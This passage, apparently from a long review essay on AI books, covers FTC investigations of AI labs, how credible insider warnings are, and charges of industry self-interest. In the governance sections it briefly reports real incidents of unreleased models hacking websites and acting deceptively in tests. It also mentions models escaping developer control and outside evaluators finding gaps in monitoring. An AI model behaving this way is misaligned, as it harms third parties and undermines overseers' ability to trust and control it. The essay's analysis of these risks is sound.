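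His plan also depends on American leaders who want to share. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies. An alliance of democracies could also leave out most of the world, as existing efforts do. A United Nations advisory body looked at some of the main international initiatives on AI and found that seven rich countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred countries in none. Adeusi's *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?* says that Schaake served on that body.

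The usual objection to national rules is that a country that restrains its companies will lose to one that doesn't. Buchanan and Collins (2026), who both worked on AI in President Biden's White House, take this objection seriously in *The Bitter Struggle* and argue that democracies must not come second. But they also say that how democracies win may matter most, and that the hardest conflicts, such as the one between security and liberty, will be within democracies.

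Much of what Wheeler and Schaake want would barely slow research. A company can publish error rates or report accidents without delaying the training of its next model. In China, for example, companies have had to register public chatbots and submit them to security assessments since 2023, and Chinese developers still make the best open-weights models. The objection remains a good one against requiring a license before a company can train or release its strongest model, because months of delay could make the company lose its lead.

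### Whether officials know enough

Schaake's critics can also ask whether politicians are fit to take power back. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup* describes the 2018 hearing at which Zuckerberg had to explain to Senator Orrin Hatch that Facebook makes its money from advertising. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, calling the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI".

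Levin added that this was "kind of deliberately so", which is the best reply to the objection. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists explained new technology to members, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Schaake wants lawmakers to have independent technical advisers again, just as they have lawyers. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has hired researchers from leading companies and tests models before release, so a state can acquire this expertise if it pays for it. American agencies would have to pay much more, since the standard federal pay scale stops at about $200,000.

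Most members of Warnock's committee were not embryologists either. They needed experts to tell them what happens to an embryo at 15 days, but they did not need a biology degree to decide what to allow.

Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle. Colorado's legislators knew enough to pass the first comprehensive state law on AI, with a duty of care and a ban on algorithmic discrimination, but they later removed both provisions. Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law.

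### The neglect of misalignment

These authors have less to say about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. Harding writes that AI "is not human" but "is us", meaning that a biased system has usually learned its bias from data about people. This is true of discrimination, but it doesn't help much with a system that finds a harmful shortcut no person showed it. In March 2026 Wheeler and Baer said that their concern, the concentration of power, was "not hypothetical", in contrast to "doomsday scenarios" of machines escaping control. Within seven months, companies had disclosed several incidents, real but far from doomsday, in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests.

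A public agency could be just as careless with a misaligned system as a company, so accountability is not enough. Still, private power can make the problem worse. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model, with a 1 percent chance of an accident costing the world $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the world would lose on average. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it would gain on average from the release. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would stop the release, even if it knew no more about alignment than the company did.

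People who fear corporate power and people who fear misalignment disagree about competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that some AI companies want exemptions from antitrust law so they can agree to limit AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts their sincerity because they are also asking for more safety rules. Anyone who mainly fears corporate power should be suspicious too, because antitrust law exists to stop dominant firms from agreeing on what to sell. But if the main danger is misaligned AI, and no company will slow down alone, such an agreement might be worth allowing. Governments could reduce the conflict by setting the limit themselves, so that companies don't have to negotiate it in private.

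### What the FTC can do with a law from 1914

Wheeler complains that the FTC, the American consumer protection and competition agency, works under a main statute from 1914. The agency is now testing the reach of that statute on AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The probe also covers METR, one of the outside evaluators that Suleyman's plan for audits depends on. The day before the official's confirmation, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

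On 14 October the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that it asked about security incidents, safeguards, and marketing and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

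So the old law is good for getting information. An outside evaluator like METR needs a company's permission, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce a demand that a company refuses.

Using the information will be harder. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a company misled its customers about something that mattered to them. It might succeed if a company advertised tight control over its models while they were breaking into websites, but a company that had promised nothing would be safer. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The owner of a hacked website may never have been a customer, and an accident that did little damage may not count as substantial injury. A near miss during testing may not break either rule, even though it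 is what a safety regulator would most want to prevent from happening again.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense under this law, so it negotiates an order and fines the company if it breaks that order. It finalized a privacy order with Facebook in 2012 and fined the company $5 billion for violations in 2019, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue. The agency can also change what a company does. In 2023 it got the drugstore chain Rite Aid to agree to stop using facial recognition for five years, and it has made other companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. Anthropic's statement that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models is therefore plausible.

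The FTC has no power to approve a model before release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House also had no law to use when it wanted to restrict Mythos, an Anthropic model with abilities relevant to national security. It instead made a request, which Anthropic could in theory have ignored. This supports Wheeler's case for a new statute, since a request with no legal standard behind it protects neither the public if the company refuses nor the company if the government is unreasonable.

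Anthropic has told investors that it expects to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not that expectation is fair, there is a real risk that the FTC could go easy on the president's friends and investigate his critics, because it answers so directly to him. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered companies to report safety incidents immediately. State attorneys general provide a partial check because they don't answer to the president. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

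## Whether inside knowledge makes a warning more credible

Anyone who has run a leading AI company already knows much of what the FTC is now demanding documents to learn. That is a good reason to listen to Suleyman. But people believe insiders for three different reasons, which may not all apply to the same author. An insider may have seen facts that others can't, may be competent to judge what those facts mean, and may be willing to speak against his own interest.

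LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who points out that an expert who misleads people and a sincere speaker who doesn't know the subject are both unreliable guides.

### What each author was in a position to know

Suleyman has the best access. When he wrote that Inflection had matched GPT-3's language skills with a much smaller system, he was reporting on his own company's work. But *The Coming Wave* contains surprisingly little first-hand information like this. AlphaGo, halicin, the falling price of sequencing a genome and the leak at Pirbright were all public knowledge, and a diligent journalist could have put together most of the book. The claim that one person could kill a billion people comes from a professor Suleyman heard at a seminar.

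He is also not a research scientist. He left Oxford without finishing a degree in philosophy and theology, and at DeepMind he led the work of turning research into products. That work makes him a good judge of how quickly companies release products and how hard investors push them. Reviewing the book for *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood went further and called his authority "sound" on both AI and synthetic biology because he co-founded DeepMind. The company has done important work in biology, notably AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but predicting those shapes on a computer doesn't teach anyone how hard it is to grow a pathogen.

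Kissinger had watched leaders handle nuclear crises but had no technical training, and he learned about AI largely from his co-authors and from people like Amodei. Schmidt has a doctorate in computer science and Mundie spent about two decades at Microsoft, so together the three cover both statecraft and computing. But they write as one author throughout *Genesis*, so when the book predicts what a superintelligence will do, a reader can't tell which of them is vouching for the prediction. Kissinger's name shouldn't make a technical forecast more believable.

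Harari has neither kind of access. He trained as a historian of medieval and early modern warfare and works from published sources. His lack of access hurts his credibility less than one might expect, because readers can check those sources and don't have to take his word for what happens in a laboratory.

Even experts with excellent access and competence disagree about the danger, so a reader who decides to trust insiders still has to choose between them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research that today's AI systems build on, and both went on to work for large technology companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity.

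### How far a warning should move a reader

The value of a warning depends on how often insiders would give the same warning if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that insiders warn 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 cases, 200 are dangerous and produce 120 warnings, while the other 800 produce 80. So 120 of the 200 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

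Now suppose that insiders know just as much as before but also benefit from warning, perhaps because it brings attention. They then warn 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. In the same 1,000 cases, they give 160 correct warnings and 480 false ones, so a warning raises belief in the danger to only 25 percent.

When insiders lose so little by warning, a reader can learn more from an insider's silence than from a warning. If an insider could have gained by warning and didn't, the reader's belief would fall from 20 to about 11 percent, a bigger change than the warning produced.

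A warning is more credible when the person giving it expects to lose money by it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) Hardly anyone who thought AI was safe would take that risk. No one who wrote one of the three main books is known to have risked anything comparable by publishing it.

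All this applies only to taking someone's word. If Suleyman shows that computing costs have fallen, the evidence is equally good whoever presents it.

### Experiments on speaking against interest

Psychologists have tested whether listeners reason in roughly this way. In the best-known experiment, published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which a convicted criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Other students read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal had almost no influence when he asked for leniency. When he asked for stricter law enforcement, he was very persuasive, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* also notes, and did about as well as the official.

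In a 1978 experiment, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at why this happens. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment in detail. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The description left participants roughly neutral. They then read a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who argued for protecting the river in every version. The researchers varied whether participants were told he had a background with industry or with environmental groups, and whether his audience was company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

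A lawyer with an environmental background seemed sincere, but participants thought his background had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. A lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, which she calls a reporting bias. Both were less persuasive than a lawyer who said something his background or his audience gave him reason not to say.

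Readers of the AI books have reason to watch for both insincerity and knowledge bias. Suleyman's warning to the executives in that West Coast boardroom is more credible than the same warning in a book he sells. But even if he is honest, someone who has spent his career among people who believe in AI may overestimate it, much as Kissinger may have seen a balance of power wherever he looked.

An AI executive's interest is also harder to identify than a criminal's. A warning will impress readers who expect executives to play down the risks of their product, but not readers who think that calling a product dangerously powerful is a way of advertising it.

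The effect isn't entirely reliable. Wood mentions a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that credible sources usually persuade people better, though in some conditions credibility is a liability.

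Trust can also make people careless. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, showed participants a claim and a table of statistics that contradicted it. Such tables are easy to misread. If 200 of 300 patients recover with a drug and 70 of 100 recover without it, the drug looks better, even though the recovery rates are 67 and 70 percent. Participants interpreted the table better when a lobbyist argued for his own company's product than when he argued against it. This difference did not appear with another kind of interested speaker, so it may not hold generally. If it holds for books, readers impressed that an executive is warning against his own industry may check his evidence less carefully than they would check a sales pitch.

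An author's standing may not matter for long. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles that differed only in the source they named. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. Students discounted the untrustworthy sources at first, but four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared, because they remembered the content and no longer connected it with the source. Readers who at first discount Suleyman's argument because they distrust him may likewise come to accept it within weeks.

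### Whom the public trusts about AI

Most surveys find little trust in company leaders. In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology leaders. At least 65 percent distrusted each of them on AI, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 percent, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both endorsed *Genesis*.

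Morning Consult polled 1,501 American adults in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). It found that 54 percent had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. The network's summary adds that "CEOs are not" trusted, but it gives only the shares who trust them a lot (13 percent) and not at all (34 percent), so they can't be ranked against Congress. Asked whose judgment on AI regulation they would trust more, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive and 40 percent weren't sure. Heavy AI users preferred the chief executive by 44 to 34 percent.

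People may trust the scientists more because they are described as "independent". ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports research in which people also trusted AI scientists less than scientists in general.

Former officials are unlikely to gain much credibility from their old jobs either. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people who thought the federal government could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who thought it could by 28 percentage points. The gap was 14 points for AI companies and 3 for schools and universities. That question is about using AI rather than telling the truth about it, but CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar doubts about government policy.

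Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is probably the most useful survey for judging these books, although its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI. The firm asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. They trusted university researchers and international bodies most, and one in five trusted nobody. That share rose to 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so the readers most open to a warning are also unusually suspicious of whoever gives it. Only the people who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, and few of them are likely to buy a long book on the subject.

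Distrust of executives hasn't made people dismiss the danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. By then, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. The polls can't show whether people treated these statements as they treated the criminal's plea for stricter courts or had reached the same conclusion on their own.

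### What reviewers and endorsers added

Some reviewers thought the positions the authors had held made their warnings more credible. Bayesian Investor wrote that *Genesis* "lends a bit of authority to concerns about AI", and recommended it to people who respect Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people connected with technology companies. This advice is slightly odd because two of the book's three authors come from technology companies.

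In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs compared Suleyman to the founders of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who had worked on the atomic bomb and began warning the public about it in 1945. The comparison is slightly generous to him, because by the time those scientists spoke up, everyone knew that the bomb worked and what it had done to two cities. They were mainly asking people to trust them about what would happen next, whereas Suleyman also had to persuade readers that the most dangerous systems could exist.

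Endorsements add much less to a warning's credibility than their number suggests, because the endorsers may not be independent witnesses. In the first example above, a second warning from an independent insider would raise the reader's belief from 60 to 90 percent. If the second insider is just repeating the first, belief stays at 60 percent. If there is an even chance that he is repeating the first, it rises only to about 69 percent.

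According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, Goethals and Nelson found that people are swayed more by others like themselves on matters of taste, but gain more confidence on matters of fact when someone unlike them agrees, because similar people may share the same mistaken information. By that standard, one technology executive's praise for another's book is weak support for its predictions. Gates's comment on *Nexus* is stronger support than most such praise because he admits his earlier view was wrong.

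Altman's endorsement of *Genesis* hardly supports the book's warning. The trade publication The National CIO Review put the endorsement at the top of its notice of the book. In it, Altman says AI may be "one of the greatest technological revolutions ever" and foresees "almost limitless possibility, along with very complex new challenges", which someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could also have said.

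Publishers also choose which endorsements to print. If a publisher sends a manuscript to 20 prominent people and 14 of them dislike it, the publisher can still fill the back cover with endorsements from the other six, and readers won't know that the 14 disliked it.

### The books' own effect

No known study measures how any of these books affected public opinion or policy. Bayesian Investor expected Kissinger's name to sway political and military leaders, which is plausible but a guess.

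National surveys make it unlikely that the books had a large effect on American public opinion. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026). But Pew had already measured 52 percent in early August 2023, a month before *The Coming Wave* came out. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, so it was lower after the three main books had appeared than in the year the first came out. Concern might have fallen further without the books, and they could still have a large effect on policy by influencing a few hundred well-placed readers, too few to change a poll result.

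An experiment could at least measure how an author's name affects what readers believe. Researchers could give people the same passage about engineered viruses, attribute it to a technology executive, a former secretary of state or a university biologist, and ask what they believe that day and again a month later. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, they would need about 1,600 people for each name.

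## The charge of self-interest

Since 2023, many critics have accused AI executives of profiting from the fear they spread, but they make four different claims. Warnings may advertise a product's power, invite rules that shut out rivals, distract from present harms, or excuse the author for building what he fears. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### What the authors stood to gain

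Suleyman had the most direct interest. In June 2023, about ten weeks before *The Coming Wave* came out, his company Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Schmidt. So Schmidt had invested in Suleyman's company when he endorsed the book. Microsoft hired Suleyman the following March in a $650 million deal that, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*, "effectively absorbed" Inflection.

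From 2018 to 2021 Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. The commission urged the government to raise its non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, though it found no sign that he had broken any rule. He has since gone into military drones, and his company Swift Beat agreed in 2025 to supply them to Ukraine.

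Mundie was advising Microsoft and investing in young AI companies when the publisher announced *Genesis*. His financial interest is harder to measure, since private consultants rarely publish their fees.

Karp's book comes closest to a sales pitch, because it argues that the West must build AI weapons and his company, Palantir, sells software for them. Governments provided 55 percent of Palantir's revenue in 2024, and in August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

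Harari earns his money from books and paid talks. His books have sold 50 million copies, which would have earned him $50 million at only a dollar a copy. An alarming book may sell better than a calm one, but he would have earned just as much from a bestseller accusing technology companies of inventing the danger.

### Fear as advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". He argues that technology leaders present themselves as geniuses whose creations are so brilliant that they are dangerous. He complains that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best.

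The charge of self-interest assumes that investors or customers want powerful AI, that a warning persuades them a company has it, and that executives give warnings partly for that reason. The first two assumptions are plausible, at least for investors. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and the decision brought the company enormous publicity. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

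The third is much harder to show. A marketing plan that recommended talking about extinction would be good evidence. Researchers could also show investors a company prospectus with and without a warning and ask how much they would pay for a share. Nobody seems to have published such a plan or experiment.

Ball's own examples fit the theory badly. The alarm he describes began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", an accusation few companies would want to publicize. Geoffrey Hinton also left Google before he spoke out. And as Ball acknowledges, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

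Ball answers that the industry has come to believe its own myth. That may be true, but the charge is then bias rather than dishonesty. Sincere believers can still be wrong, and examining their reasons is the way to find out whether they are.

### Rules that keep rivals out

In October 2023 two prominent AI researchers accused the large companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve themselves. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want open-source rivals. He wanted "thoughtful regulation" but called proposals to license AI "colossally dumb", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023)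 reported that LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name. He predicted that a small number of companies would control AI.

Rules can have this effect. If every developer must pay $5 million a year for audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, and a start-up with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's AI safety law of 2025, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

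Ng's argument is stronger for open weights. A company that publishes a model can't monitor how people use it afterwards, so a license that required such monitoring would in practice ban publication, whatever the company's size. Suleyman wanted limits on publishing the most advanced models while his own company was building closed ones.

LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta. The company relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that would suit them, and that they disagreed about what the rules should be.

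OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If the large companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed it. They may have wanted only rules they could write themselves, which would still be regulatory capture, but of a different kind from the one Ng described.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Outsiders could then compare the company's public statements with its private requests.

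*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The threatened harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

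Safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that leaving it available might do. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

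The draft is decent evidence that Anthropic's interests influenced its proposals, but it doesn't fit Ng's theory. A company trying to shut out rivals would want expensive licenses and strict evaluators. The draft proposed neither, and its weak blocking power would have helped a competitor as much as Anthropic. Hashim's explanation, that Anthropic wanted protection from a government that had treated it harshly, is more convincing.

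If Anthropic supports a strict bill, critics can say it wants to keep out rivals, and if it supports a weak one, they can say it wants to protect itself. To test the charge of self-interest, they have to decide beforehand what an honest company would ask for, which might be rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors.

Anthropic replied within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law and would revise the wording on state laws. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model could be abused. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and answers that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

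Amodei gave a longer defense on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read the text and that some congressional offices had asked for it. In a Chinese translation of his full post, published in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he accepts responsibility for the mistakes and calls the section on state laws too broad. He wrote that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes basically no sense. He conceded that Anthropic is not free of bias.

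Amodei argues that a rule requiring an agency to justify itself to a court can be stricter than it sounds, because the agency has to be rigorous, while one that can block anything it likes may become careless and approve too much. This argument has some merit, but American drug regulation suggests that who bears the burden of proof matters more. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and the usual complaint about the regulator is that it is too slow, not too lax. Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government, which would know far less about the model than the company did.

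Amodei now promises to support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself. He also wants regulators to be able to delay or block a release, and federal rules that mostly leave states free to go further. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company. Congress will probably give him chances to keep his promise in 2027, and the bills Anthropic supports then will be better evidence of its motives than the leak or the apology.

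### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. LeCun made a similar complaint that autumn, citing the exploitation of workers as a present harm. The charge of self-interest adds that companies like to discuss extinction because dealing with present harms would cost them money now.

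The charge assumes that concern is limited, so people who worry more about one danger worry less about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

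The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

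One contrary result came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

A few alarming headlines don't seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. But the participants answered questions in a single sitting and didn't have to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a legislative committee has 20 days for hearings on AI and spends five on extinction, it has 15 left for everything else. If the same warnings persuade it to hold 30 days of hearings, it has 25. Researchers could check which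 has happened by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after 2023.

In the autumn of 2025, California lawmakers passed both SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, and a disclosure rule for companion chatbots.

Talk of extinction may not be a very effective distraction anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns centered on extinction have not mobilized the public in a lasting way, whereas people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours much the same about superintelligence. His own book covers surveillance, crime and lost jobs at far greater length than machines escaping human control, so this part of the charge hardly applies to it.

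### Building what one warns about

In the same September 2023 interview, Wiblin put the last part of the charge to Suleyman, asking whether he was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. Wiblin quoted the book's call for "buying time, slowing down" and pointed out that Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers.

Suleyman was open about the scale of Inflection's computing cluster, which had 6,000 H100 chips running and would have 22,000 by December. At roughly $30,000 each, the 22,000 chips alone would cost about $660 million, half of what the company had raised in June.

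He gave Wiblin four reasons for building it:

- The main threat to states is the spread of power to many people, not the existence of large models.
- A training run of that size is not dangerous in itself.
- The incentives to build are so strong that "me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood" of others building the same models.
- Companies that take part can influence the rules, as Inflection had done by joining the White House commitments.

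He added that he would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary.

The third reason is better than it sounds. Nvidia could not make enough H100s in 2023, so if Inflection hadn't bought its chips, another company probably would have. Suleyman could also consistently want a limit on everyone while declining to stop alone, just as someone can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

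But every company can use this reason, and if they all do, none will slow down, even if all would prefer to. A chief executive who believed the book could have offered to pause if the other leading developers did too. Inflection would have lost little if they refused, and the offer would have shown whether he was sincere.

Suleyman's own experience counts against the fourth reason. He told Wiblin that at DeepMind he had spent a huge amount of his time trying to put the company under outside oversight. He and his colleagues worked for two years to set up a Google ethics board with nine independent members. The board collapsed within about a week in 2019, after critics objected to the inclusion of the Heritage Foundation's conservative president. Google's parent company then lost interest in a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone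 its work affected. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of outside oversight. If a co-founder couldn't secure it in ten years on the inside, insiders have less influence than he suggested.

He also argued that people can make progress on safety only by building the latest systems. This argument was more persuasive when outsiders had almost no access to those systems. METR and Redwood have since found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring without building a leading model, though they needed the company's permission. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, advised people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

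The promise to step back has held up worst. In 2023 Suleyman said of Inflection, "we're not trying to build a superintelligence". When he joined Microsoft, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level AI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He therefore worked briefly under a binding limit on computing power, rather like the ones his book recommends, and called it "a big limitation". After the limit ended, he announced a superintelligence team and said of the Trump administration's AI adviser, "David's totally right, we should accelerate."

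Suleyman added that developers should go only as fast as they can without causing harm, and he wants his systems to have limited autonomy. In December 2025 he pledged to stop development if AI began to threaten humanity, as Open Magazine reported. To make that pledge credible, Microsoft would have to publish the test that triggers a halt and let an outsider decide whether a system has failed it.

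None of this proves that he wrote the book as an excuse. A critic would need evidence that the warning made it easier for him to build, for instance by winning over recruits who would otherwise have refused to join. But there is also no well-documented case of his fears leading him to give up something valuable. Inflection did avoid autonomy and self-improvement, but he said the company could be extremely successful without them.

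### When a motive should matter

Suleyman told Wiblin that, because he had a conflict of interest, he hoped other people would make the case against publishing the most advanced models. "Well, I don't run an AI company, and I think you're right," Wiblin replied. The argument was equally strong coming from either man, because its premises were the same.

A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Once someone has checked the claim, the interest has no further bearing on whether it is true. LeCun denied that AI threatens humanity and Altman warned that it might, and both men worked for companies with a stake in the answer. If those interests made their claims false, both would be false, even though AI either threatens humanity or it doesn't.

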